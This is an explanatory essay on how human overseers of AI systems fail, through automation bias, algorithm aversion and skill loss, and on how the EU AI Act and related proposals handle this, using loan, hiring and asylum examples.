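# Should Rules on Human Oversight of AI Be Built Around the Known Failings of Human Overseers?

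## What human oversight of AI is and how overseers fail

Human oversight of AI means that a person monitors an AI system in use and has the power to question, change or stop what it does. Many lawmakers let companies and public bodies use AI for serious decisions only if someone oversees it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 policy documents from around the world, from statutes to manuals for particular algorithms. He concluded that their writers assume people can oversee algorithms and rarely cite evidence for this.

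Suppose a bank uses an AI system to recommend whether to approve or refuse loan applications, and a loan officer confirms or changes each recommendation. The bank reviews a year of her cases and finds that she confirmed most of the system's mistaken refusals, and that a fair number of her changes made the decision worse. Should lawmakers require more checking from her, a different kind of checking, or none?

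The officer is only one of the people who could oversee the system. Before any decision, a credit manager can limit what the system may do, for example by barring it from using postcodes. During a decision, the officer can change the recommendation before it takes effect. Afterwards, an auditor can read through last month's refusals and ask the developer to retrain the system if they show a pattern. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) separate "during" from "after" by whether oversight can still change the decision, not by when it happens. If the bank holds its letters until a reviewer has checked the day's batch, the reviewer can still stop a wrong one, so this counts as oversight during the decision. An auditor who reads the letters a week after the bank posts them can only improve later decisions.

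Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that effective oversight often needs several layers: people who correct single outputs, developers who monitor the system's behaviour over many cases, and compliance officers who enforce legal duties. Green, by contrast, uses "human oversight" only for judgement at the moment of decision. The classic experiments on failing overseers also concern that moment, so their evidence that people such as loan officers check outputs poorly does not yet show that auditors fail too.

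### Taking part in a decision and overseeing it

The bank could set up its software to hold every letter until the officer clicks "approve", or to send the letters at six o'clock unless she stops them. Baum and Laux call the officer a gate in the first case and a switch in the second. Their causal test is whether a decision would still come out without the person. Engineers and lawyers often call the gate a "human in the loop" and the switch a "human on the loop", though they use both phrases loosely.

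An officer at the gate must approve every letter before it goes out, but she can do so without exercising any judgement. If she has two hundred files and a button, she can release them all without opening one. This is rubber-stamping, the approval of outputs as a formality. An overseer in Baum and Laux's sense must be systematically prepared for the role and in a position to monitor consciously and to intervene, so as to reduce the risks from the AI substantially. Someone at a switch who meets those conditions may protect applicants better than someone at a gate who does not.

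Baum and Laux also see a difficulty specific to the gate, which is that she helps to run the process she is there to watch. That keeps her engaged and familiar with it but leaves her with less of the distance a critic needs. Often the bank will have nobody else to watch it, and in that case they suggest that someone independent of the front line review the pattern of decisions.

The distinction has legal consequences in Europe. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". A bank may not escape this restriction merely by having a person sign off on the result, because in *SCHUFA*, a case about a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

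### Following the machine too readily

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output more than its reliability warrants. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person fails to act because the system gave no alert. For example, the system does not flag that a loan applicant's stated income is double the figure on her payslips, and the loan officer does not notice either. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice despite available evidence against it. For example, the system recommends refusing a loan over missed payments, and the officer refuses it even though the file shows that the payments belong to another customer with the same name. Researchers also describe complacency, in which people monitor an automated system less closely when it seems to be working well.

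Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested whether people miss events because of automation or would have missed them anyway. Skitka's final report on the research for NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving circle, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed others when gauges went into a red zone. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the map and gauges were always right but that the aid was not completely reliable. The aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly, gave no prompt for six, and gave a wrong instruction for the other six.

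Students with the aid missed the six unannounced events 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without it. The scoring was lenient, since any response, even a wrong one, counted as having noticed. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the accurate gauges and map were on the same screen. Only one student never made this error, and nearly a quarter made it at every opportunity.

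The aid improved the students' overall performance, even though it made them worse at catching failures. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and those without it to about 84, because the aid helped on the 88 ordinary events more than it hurt on the other 12. That trade-off may be excellent for a bank sorting routine applications and terrible where a single missed failure brings down an aircraft.

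The participants were undergraduates earning course credit, but trained pilots behaved similarly in a simulation. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), which covers both studies, reports that the experimenters reminded the pilots before the flight that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots still shut down an engine in response to a false fire message. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire.

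Skitka's article suggests several reasons why people do this, including a preference for the least mental effort, the habit of slacking off when others share a task, and deference to the computer as an authority. Her data give some support to the second, since students who felt that the aid had taken over the monitoring made more errors of both kinds. Exaggerated faith in the machine explains less than one might expect, because the students relied on the aid too much even though they underrated it. On average, they guessed that it was right to prompt or stay silent about 81% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%.

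Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the existing experiments and explained complacency mainly in terms of attention. They found that it appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. This fits the flight simulation well, because the joystick needed constant work and the gauges mostly did not. It also fits a loan officer with a ringing phone. People attend to the tasks that usually need it, so they can miss a rare failure elsewhere. On this view, complacency and automation bias overlap heavily, and even a conscientious person can suffer from both.

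Omission errors fit this account well, but commission errors are more mixed. An officer who wrongly confirms a refusal may never have opened the payslips, may have opened them without taking in what they showed, or may have seen the discrepancy and talked herself out of it. Lack of attention explains the first case better than the third, and the remedy for one may do nothing for the other. Philosophers have not settled on one account either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) still discusses rival accounts, including one based on mental short cuts and another on excessive trust.

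### What years of watching do to an overseer

Those experiments lasted a few hours at most. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) asked what happens to people who watch machines for a living. She wrote about industrial plants, with some examples from flight decks. Her argument starts with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and so automates as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

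Taking over requires skill, and skills fade without use. A formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be an inexperienced one in an emergency. Taking over also requires knowing what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes arrived a quarter to half an hour before a shift to find this out, but a monitor who has to step in suddenly has no time to do so. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than for ordinary work.

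Watching an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a source of information for more than about half an hour when little was happening. An alarm can monitor it instead, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers can make the operator keep a log, but the operator can copy figures into it without taking them in.

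Bainbridge considered another irony more serious. The company installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, yet it asks the operator to check that the system is working properly. She called this "an impossible task". If the computer takes more factors into account than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can confirm in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can at most judge whether the result looks acceptable.

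These problems apply only partly to a loan officer. She does not have to steady a chemical plant in seconds, and an application can wait while she thinks. The loss of skill applies fully, though. After three years of confirming recommendations, she will have assessed few applications from scratch, and a colleague who joined last month may never have assessed any. Bainbridge reported a similar worry in 1983, that plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators and that later generations would not have those skills. The "impossible task" applies less well, because it concerns checking the computer's reasoning on the computer's own data. Sometimes the officer knows something that is not in the data, for example that a gap in an applicant's income was parental leave. She can then correct the system even if she could not analyse the data better than it does.

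Baum and Laux apply Bainbridge's point to the difference between gates and switches. Moving a person from taking part in each decision to supervising from outside may make effective oversight harder, since the person must stay alert without the engagement of doing the work. Bainbridge thought that practice and simulators could help, and noted that the systems that fail least may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, are more sceptical of such remedies. They extend her idea that a solution can worsen the problem it is meant to solve to the field's standard tools, including training and procedures.

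### Rejecting good advice, and choosing which advice to believe

Overseers also err in the opposite direction, by rejecting a system's advice even when it is more accurate than a person's. This tendency is called algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, traced it partly to seeing a system make mistakes. In the first of their five studies, 361 people played a university admissions officer and forecast how well real business students had done. Before the main task, some saw a statistical model's forecasts for fifteen cases beside the true results, some saw how their own forecasts had turned out, some saw both, and some had no practice. Each person then chose whether their cash bonus for ten new cases would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

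The model beat the human forecasters in all five studies. But people who had watched it perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it do better than a person. They seem to forgive a human error more readily than the same error from a machine.

Participants in that first study made one choice covering all ten cases, so the study shows whether people will use a system, not how well they overrule it case by case. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. This could reassure a bank that wants its officers to accept a new system, but it should reassure applicants less, because the power to override may win the officers' acceptance whether or not their changes are improvements.

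People can also show selective adherence, which means following a system's advice when it fits their prejudices and setting it aside when it does not. VU Amsterdam's *What influence does AI have on public sector decision-makers?* describes three experiments on this by Madalina Busuioc, a researcher there. In one, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when it concerned a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference, and the experiments found no ordinary automation bias. Civil servants who took part soon after a Dutch scandal over a discriminatory algorithm used in childcare benefits did not show the prejudiced pattern, perhaps because the scandal had made them more cautious.

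Overseers sometimes trust a system too much and sometimes override it. Green cites police in London who greatly overrated the credibility of computer-generated face matches, and American judges who often detain defendants despite recommendations to release them.

Two measures help distinguish these failings. The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the overseer corrects, and the false override rate is the share of its correct outputs that she changes. Omission and commission errors lower the catch rate, while algorithm aversion tends to raise the false override rate. Either rate is close to useless without the other, because an officer could catch every mistake by reversing every recommendation, or avoid all false overrides by confirming every recommendation. Both rates can also look respectable when an officer shows selective adherence, if the errors she misses are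 mostly ones that hurt one group. Banks will have trouble measuring the rates, because they can't find out whether an applicant they refused would have repaid.

### From how overseers behave to what the rules should be

The claim that overseers err describes behaviour, so concluding that lawmakers should change the rules takes more premises. Green thinks the great majority of the evidence counts against overseers, but he still rejects two quick conclusions from it: that governments should let algorithms decide alone, and that they should never use algorithms.

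If the loan officer catches one in three of the system's mistakes, a lawmaker who wants her to check more must believe that extra time or a second reader would raise that figure. To justify changing how she checks, the lawmaker needs some idea of why she misses the mistakes she does. To justify dropping her, the lawmaker must show that she does more harm by overriding the system when it is right than she prevents by catching its mistakes. The lawmaker must also assume that only the accuracy of the result matters, which no experiment can establish. Someone who thinks the bank owes a refused applicant a person's judgement could accept all the figures and still keep the officer.

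Whether overseers fail also depends on the standard used to judge them. The students with the automated aid did worse than the students without it if one counts only the times the aid failed, but better if one counts the whole flight. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective. The person may take over when the system fails, detect its errors and decide whether to override them, or rely on it so well that the two together outperform either alone. The same officer could meet the second standard and fail the third, and which one she should meet depends on what lawmakers want from her.

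Finally, a lawmaker needs some confidence that a written rule can change what the officer does. EU lawmakers evidently had that confidence when they wrote into the AI Act that overseers should remain aware of automation bias.

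## The view that a person should be required and warned about automation bias

The European Union's AI Act is the main example of a law that requires an overseer and addresses a known failing of overseers. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those with listed sensitive uses, such as education, asylum and credit scoring, and those in regulated products, such as medical devices. A competent person must be able to oversee such a system and stay aware of automation bias while doing so. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias.

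The European Commission included automation bias in its first draft of April 2021. In an opinion, the European Parliament warned that people might come to trust AI more than their own judgement. It cited experiments and, like Bainbridge, worried that people would miss chances to practise their skills. Lawmakers left this explanation out of the final recitals, which state the reasons for a law. Laux and Ruschemeier found nothing in the legislative history to explain why lawmakers had named this bias and no other.

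### What providers and deployers must do

The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system (the software company in the loan example), and the deployer, which uses it (the bank). According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider may build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both.

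Article 14(4) then lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, particularly when the system informs or recommends decisions that people take;
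- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

The warning is one item in a list that also covers the overseer's knowledge and powers. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, Article 14(5) also requires a check by two people, with some exceptions.

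The deployer's duty is shorter. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the bank must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Lawmakers set no minimum hours of training or maximum number of files per day, and Article 26(3) leaves the bank free to organise its own staff. Neither article obliges anyone to measure the loan officer's catch rate or false override rate. The Act is stricter about the AI system, which providers must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand, according to the current text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

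These duties do not yet bind anyone. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 lawmakers postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the listed uses, such as the bank's, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. A provider that lawfully puts even one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date may keep selling that model without meeting the duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A bank could therefore be using exempt software for years after 2027.

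The amendment did not change the wording on oversight. The law firm Osborne Clarke compared the old and new texts line by line and marked no changes in Article 14 or Article 26(2). But lawmakers made two other changes that could matter. The Commission may now limit duties, including those in Article 14, for AI in some regulated products where product law already protects people at least as well. Lawmakers also rewrote the general duty on AI literacy, meaning people's understanding of the AI they work with, so that companies must support it but need not guarantee "any specific level" of it in any individual.

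### The case for a general duty

Article 14 has to cover a loan officer who can spend an afternoon on a file, a radiologist with a queue of scans and an official deciding an asylum claim. These people make different mistakes for different reasons. A rule that every overseer spend ten minutes on each case might help the loan officer but would be useless to someone who has to stop a machine within seconds. Even Laux and Ruschemeier, who criticise the Act at length, accept that the measures must vary by case, because a single list for every use would probably miss something important about the setting.

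Scientific uncertainty also favours loose wording. Researchers disagree about what causes automation bias, and they know little about how it interacts with algorithm aversion, or whether the two might cancel out. A legislature that wrote one theory, or one number from a flight simulator, into law might be stuck with it for decades. A duty to keep overseers aware of the problem commits lawmakers to very little and lets the people who know the work decide what to do about it. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves suggest that the weak wording reflects this uncertainty.

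Defenders can add that the Act treats the overseer as a backstop. Providers must first reduce risks through design, data quality and testing, and oversight deals particularly with the risks that remain. Even a loan officer who misses most of the remaining errors may be worth having. Any better checking method that researchers find later will be useful only if she has the power to override and stop the system, which Article 14 already secures.

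All this supports a flexible duty more than a duty of awareness in particular. Skitka's students underrated their automated aid and still followed most of its wrong instructions. Knowing that a machine errs is different from knowing that one tends to follow it anyway, so the experiment does not settle whether the Act's warning would work. But it gives lawmakers a reason to ask for trials of awareness training before relying on that training.

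### Proving that an overseer was unaware

Suppose the officer confirms a refusal based on payments that another customer with the same name missed. The applicant complains, and a national authority considers fining the provider for failing to enable the officer to remain aware of automation bias. What would the authority have to prove?

Awareness is an inner state, but it can in principle be proved. Laux and Ruschemeier note that courts already establish inner states, for instance when they decide whether a defendant acted with intent. They reject the defence that the provider only had to make awareness possible and that the officer's actual state of mind was the bank's responsibility. Oversight under Article 14 has to be effective, they argue, and that word would be meaningless if a provider never had to check whether its warnings work. On their reading, if automation bias occurs, that could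 itself be evidence that the provider failed in its duty.

The difficulty then becomes proving that the bias occurred, and a single decision will rarely prove it, because bias is a pattern across many decisions. Skitka's team could compare people who used the aid with people who didn't, but the authority has only one file. The officer might have confused the two customers even without the AI system.

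An authority could in theory re-enact the bank's process as an experiment, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect this to cost too much and take too long. A standard psychological test might be cheaper, but they are discouraged by the nearest precedent, the Implicit Association Test, which tries to measure unconscious prejudice. Psychologists still argue about whether it predicts what people do. The remaining option is to have expert witnesses review the officer's working conditions. They could read her instructions and check the time stamps on her decisions. If she confirmed two hundred refusals in twenty minutes, an expert could reasonably infer that she did not read the files.

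This kind of evidence depends on records. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, subject to other laws, and banks must keep them with the documents that financial law requires. The outcome of a case may also depend on which expert the judges believe. The EU's Court of Justice does little fact-finding of its own and has looked at experts' credentials in cases where the science was uncertain. Laux and Ruschemeier expect the court to give more weight to psychologists from public or independent institutions.

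Authorities would face the same problem in routine inspections, before anyone complains. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), it is hard to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer recognises automation bias, and tests of compliance are likely to be complex.

### When nobody agrees on the right answer

An overseer has made an error by following the machine only if the machine was wrong. This is easy to establish when a gauge has been misread, but many of the decisions the AI Act covers have no agreed correct answer, as Laux and Ruschemeier show with an example from hiring.

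A provider sells a system that selects candidates for interview. It defines a result as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 30% and the men's is 40%, a ratio of 75%, so the result is unfair by the provider's definition. The employer's overseer reviews the result and approves it. She may have deferred to the system, or she may have reasonably judged that the gap shows very little with only twenty applicants, since inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal.

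The overseer need not accept the provider's 80% threshold either. Her task under Article 14 includes protecting fundamental rights, and EU courts have relied more on context than on statistics in deciding whether a group has suffered discrimination. The provider, the employer and a judge could therefore all disagree about the correct result. The problem is worse in court proceedings, another listed use, because the only way to check a judgment is through another legal procedure.

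An authority could avoid some of this difficulty by starting with plain errors of fact, such as the loan officer's mistake over the two customers. But it would then be measuring oversight where errors are easiest to see, and would learn little about the judgements of fairness for which lawmakers most wanted a person.

### Warnings from the provider, workload from the bank

Psychologists have linked automation bias to many factors, including tiredness, conscientiousness, training, workload, task difficulty, accountability for the outcome and screen design. The software company controls the screen and the instructions, but the bank decides how many files the officer handles and whether anyone holds her responsible for them. Yet lawmakers mentioned automation bias only in the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier trace this to European product safety law, which focuses on whoever makes the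 product.

A provider that cannot reduce the officer's caseload will probably just add a sentence about automation bias to the manual, and Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will think this is enough. They propose reading the two articles together. If lawmakers thought the bias important enough to name, then the "necessary" training and support in Article 26(2) should include what the bank can do about it. This reading is plausible, as they say, but a bank could answer that lawmakers named automation bias elsewhere and left it out of Article 26.

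Some of the most promising measures would not raise anyone's awareness of automation bias. Halving the officer's caseload, for example, might make her less prone to follow the machine. A bank that halved caseloads but gave no training on bias could protect applicants better than a bank that gave the training but left caseloads alone, and an inspector checking for awareness could still rate the first bank lower.

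### Why only this bias?

Overseers also reject good advice, but the Act contains no matching duty to keep them aware of this tendency, known as algorithm aversion. A provider worried about fines therefore has a reason to make the officer doubt the system, for instance by displaying warnings that it may be unreliable. She may then catch more wrong recommendations but also overturn more correct ones. Those extra mistakes harm the bank and the applicants, not the provider.

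Laux and Ruschemeier offer the charitable explanation that lawmakers may have chosen to tolerate human error as long as it does not shift decisions from people to machines. On that view, an officer who wrongly overrules the system has at least exercised her own judgement, and occasional mistakes are acceptable for the sake of human autonomy.

Someone could defend that choice openly, but the lawmakers never did, and it suits some systems better than others. Wrongly stopping a machine that can injure people usually causes only a short delay. But if a loan officer wrongly overturns a recommendation to approve, a creditworthy applicant loses the loan. The applicant is harmed just as much as if the system had made the mistake, and the Act's stated aim of protecting fundamental rights gives no reason to count that harm for less. A provider could instead design for the least expected harm from errors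 in both directions, but Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this would go beyond what Article 14(4)(b) requires.

### What "effective" oversight could demand

The article's most important claim is that the word "effectively" in Article 14(1) may require more than a warning. If awareness alone turns out not to reduce automation bias, Laux and Ruschemeier argue, providers and deployers must take proportionate measures that do, based on current evidence. Even with full compliance, a decision could still count as automated under the GDPR.

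Providers can answer that Article 14(1) concerns systems that people *can* oversee effectively, which describes the product more than anyone's performance at work. They could also point to the new sentence on AI literacy as a sign that lawmakers do not want companies to guarantee what any individual understands. Under either argument, people must still be able to oversee the system effectively, which is hard to say of a system that reliably lulls its overseers. Courts cannot rule on a breach before the duties apply, so providers will have to choose a reading without their guidance.

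Most providers will probably look to harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these standards help providers demonstrate compliance. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers.

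Laux and Ruschemeier want these standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including all the relevant biases, so that the duty changes with the evidence. Ideally, the standards would bind deployers too. The most demanding version could require testing every oversight arrangement for automation bias, although they doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would impose the expense on all high-risk systems. A cheaper version would be a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. They turned to standards partly because they thought lawmakers were unlikely to amend the Act. Lawmakers did amend it a year later but did not change Article 14.

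The proposal answers the complaint that research advances faster than legislation can be updated. It is weaker where studies conflict, because a provider could choose the studies that suit it unless somebody has the authority to determine the state of research. Laux and Ruschemeier also acknowledge that industry may capture the bodies that write standards.

In February 2026, VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) still linked oversight to the first part of a wider standard on trustworthy AI, but the drafters have since given it a part of its own. DIN, the German standards institute, published a draft of that part as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August and, according to its own listing, took public comments until 7 October. The contents page lists a clause on "Overload and conflict" and, later, one headed "Awareness of automation bias", followed by "Testing for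 automation bias". The heading on testing suggests that the drafters want more than a notice in the manual. But the two clauses on automation bias together take up less than a page, which leaves little room for a test method or a pass mark.

Improving the standards may take a while. To save time, the European standards bodies decided in 2025 that AI standards could skip the final vote if the comment round goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the drafters would then deal with the comments in the next version. If the oversight standard takes that route, a psychologist who objected this autumn to the clause on testing may have to wait until the second edition for the drafters to address the objection. Some national bodies offer their own advice. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has a non-binding guide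 to human oversight for use until the standards arrive.

### Systems that escape because they only assist

A standard on high-risk systems covers only that class, and Article 6(3) lets providers keep some systems out of it. In the current text, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, a system in a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It must also meet one of four conditions: it does a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, prepares for a person's assessment, or detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions. In the last case, the provider must not intend the system to replace or influence a finished human assessment "without proper human review".

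A system might summarise an asylum applicant's documents for the official who decides the claim. The provider could describe this as preparation and conclude that the official makes the real decision. But if the summary omits a threat the applicant received, and the official relies on it without opening the original letter, the system has shaped the outcome through an omission error. Laux and Ruschemeier point out more generally that a system designed only to support a person can still lead that person to rely on it too much. The exemption rests on the assumption that a human will judge independently, even though Article 14 reflects the worry that she may not. An exempt system also escapes the duty to enable awareness of automation bias.

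The provider makes this assessment itself before the system goes on sale, and no authority has to approve it. The provider must document its reasoning, register the system and show the documents to any authority that asks for them. The 2026 amendment reduced what it has to register. The one firm limit on the exemption is that a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk. The bank's system therefore probably remains high-risk, since it uses applicants' personal data to evaluate their finances.

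Laux and Ruschemeier would make providers address automation bias in the self-assessment, so that none could claim the exemption without considering whether users will rely too heavily on the system. They leave open whether this would reduce the risk enough. Article 6(7) of the Act already requires the Commission to delete any of the four conditions if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that people would otherwise be less well protected. Experiments in which officials over-relied on supposedly preparatory tools might provide such evidence, but somebody would first have to run them on systems that their providers had classed as low-risk.

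## The view that oversight should count only where tests show it works

The AI Act requires a bank to appoint a competent overseer for its loan system, but it does not require anyone to check whether she catches errors. Walter (2023), a researcher at the economic research institute ZEW in Mannheim, proposed such a check in *Human Oversight Done Right*, a brief published while lawmakers were still working on a draft of the Act. He wanted them to acknowledge in Article 14 that human oversight is not always reliable. He also wanted tests of oversight for every high-risk use, as part of the conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements. Where feasible, the tests should try out ways of improving the overseer's judgement, such as the feedback on past decisions that had helped participants in an experiment he ran with Biermann and Horton. He proposed that nobody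 should rely on oversight that failed the test.

The simplest form of the test compares the outcomes under oversight with those the system would have produced alone. Say the bank's system handles 1,000 applications and gets 100 wrong. The loan officer corrects 30 of these but wrongly changes 45 of the 900 correct recommendations, so the bank ends up with 115 wrong decisions instead of 100. A report that counted only her 30 corrections would make her look useful. If one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, the bank has to weight them before adding them up.

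Walter gave two answers to what should happen after a failed test. The brief recommends a mechanism in the Act that "limits or prohibits human oversight" in such cases. In an article for The Parliament Magazine, he argued instead that a system should not be used in its current form if oversight cannot prevent its biases. That article opens with the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in 2018. The car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. Removing the operator would not have made that car safer. But the bank might do better to drop the officer's review if the system alone makes fewer mistakes than officers made before the bank bought it. Walter's simple comparison cannot show which response is right, because it leaves out how well people decide without the system.

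Lawmakers granted few of these requests. Walter's complaint that the draft did not consider human error in supervision at all was too harsh, since the draft already contained the clause on automation bias. The final Act keeps that clause, but Article 14 contains no duty to test overseers, give them feedback or stop relying on them when they fail. DIN's draft standard has a clause on testing for automation bias, which might lead to tests of whether the officer follows bad advice, but Walter also wanted to know how often the officer overturns good advice.

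The word "effectively" in Article 14(1) could bring the Act closer to his proposal. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) interprets it as a minimum that oversight must reach. But without a mandatory test, the authorities may never learn which systems fall below that minimum.

### What a reviewer needs

Sterz and colleagues start from the view that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They define an overseer as effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. An AI hiring system described by Gaube and colleagues can illustrate these conditions. It transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 per cent. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower the score. For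 example, a well-qualified applicant with a cheap microphone and a Polish accent might score 35, and a hiring manager would then review the result.

Causal power means the manager can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. She lacks it if the software has already sent the rejection, or if her employer routinely ignores her changes. In the second case, her override button is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. Epistemic access means she knows enough about the situation, including the risk and what she could do about it. If she sees the score but not the transcript, she has no reason to suspect a problem.

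Self-control means that she can choose any available course of action and carry it out. By the eightieth video of the day, she may be unable to keep her mind on the task, however much she wants to. Finally, her intentions must fit the role, which means she must want to reduce the risk. A manager who dislikes foreign accents fails this condition, and a manager with conflicting duties may fail it too. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must invite only the best candidates and also prevent unfairness, when the only way to prevent it is to invite people who look less suitable.

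In each of these cases the applicant loses the interview even though a person reviewed her score. Strengthening one condition can also weaken another. If the manager has to explain her decisions, she may pay closer attention, but if she has to file a report after every override, she may let a bad score stand.

Sterz and colleagues hold that a person who meets the first three conditions is also morally responsible. On their account, a manager who had no way of knowing that the transcript was garbled is not morally responsible for the rejection, even if the company's documents name her as the person in charge. They find that the AI Act reflects the first three conditions but contains almost nothing about intentions. They also note that Article 14(4) covers understanding a system's output but not its input. For the applicant with the cheap microphone, the problem began with the input.

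These conditions cannot replace a test, because their definitions rely on words like "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues left these words vague on purpose, since different uses need different levels of knowledge and power. An inspector can confirm that the manager has a transcript and a working override button, but would have to show her garbled transcripts to learn whether she knows enough to spot them. The conditions are more useful once she has failed, because they help the company work out what to fix.

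### When several people share the job

In Gaube and colleagues' hiring case, the manager is one of three overseers. A tool warns her about poor audio and high transcription error rates. A technician watches for shifts in the scores of different groups of applicants, and a compliance officer assesses whether the problems the others report are matters of fairness. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which in this case depends on all three overseers.

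Testing the manager alone could therefore mislead the company. She might miss a garbled interview that the technician later notices in the group scores. Or she might spot the problem and report it to a compliance officer who does nothing. A good test would follow a problem from the first warning to the person who can fix it.

Before running such a test, the company needs to know who is supposed to do what. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for recording who monitors which signals, how they assess the risk, how they decide and how they can intervene. They filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the exercise exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other. But the people who filled in the template were co-authors of the framework, and they did not measure whether oversight improved.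 Gaube and colleagues still list the evaluation of oversight among the field's open problems.

### The burden of proof

Walter's proposal draws on a wider argument that a safeguard can justify a risk only to the extent that it reduces that risk. When lawmakers allow a risky use of AI because a person will check it, they treat that person as a safeguard. Railway engineers test a train's brakes before they let passengers on board. A bank that wants permission to use an AI system because its loan officer will review the output should likewise have to show that her review works. The bank gains from the permission and holds the records, so it can supply the proof far more easily than an applicant it has wrongly refused.

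The AI Act already requires providers to test the system itself, but lawmakers take the overseer's effectiveness on trust. The experiments on students and pilots give little reason for that trust. Still, the argument does not assume that overseers generally fail. Walter cites research by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which people overruled many erroneous recommendations in real use, and he wants to keep oversight wherever it achieves this. Because results vary so much between settings, he would test oversight in each one. Green also demands evidence in advance, though he would have a public agency justify both the algorithm and the human review.

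Under the burden-of-proof argument, lawmakers must stop counting an untested officer as a reason to allow the system. The bank need not remove her, just as nobody would take down a smoke alarm merely because it had never been tested. The comparison with alarms is limited, however, because keeping the officer may still do harm. She can overturn correct recommendations, and her presence can make everyone else less careful.

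Buyers, as well as lawmakers, could demand proof. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that until the Act's duties take effect, contracts will determine whether the human fallback is real, if anything does. A bank, for example, could refuse to buy the software until the provider produces test results.

### What the tests would cost

Such tests take money and skill. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* points out that companies would need specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and often several studies, to reach a reliable conclusion. They might also have to repeat the work after a software update or a change of staff.

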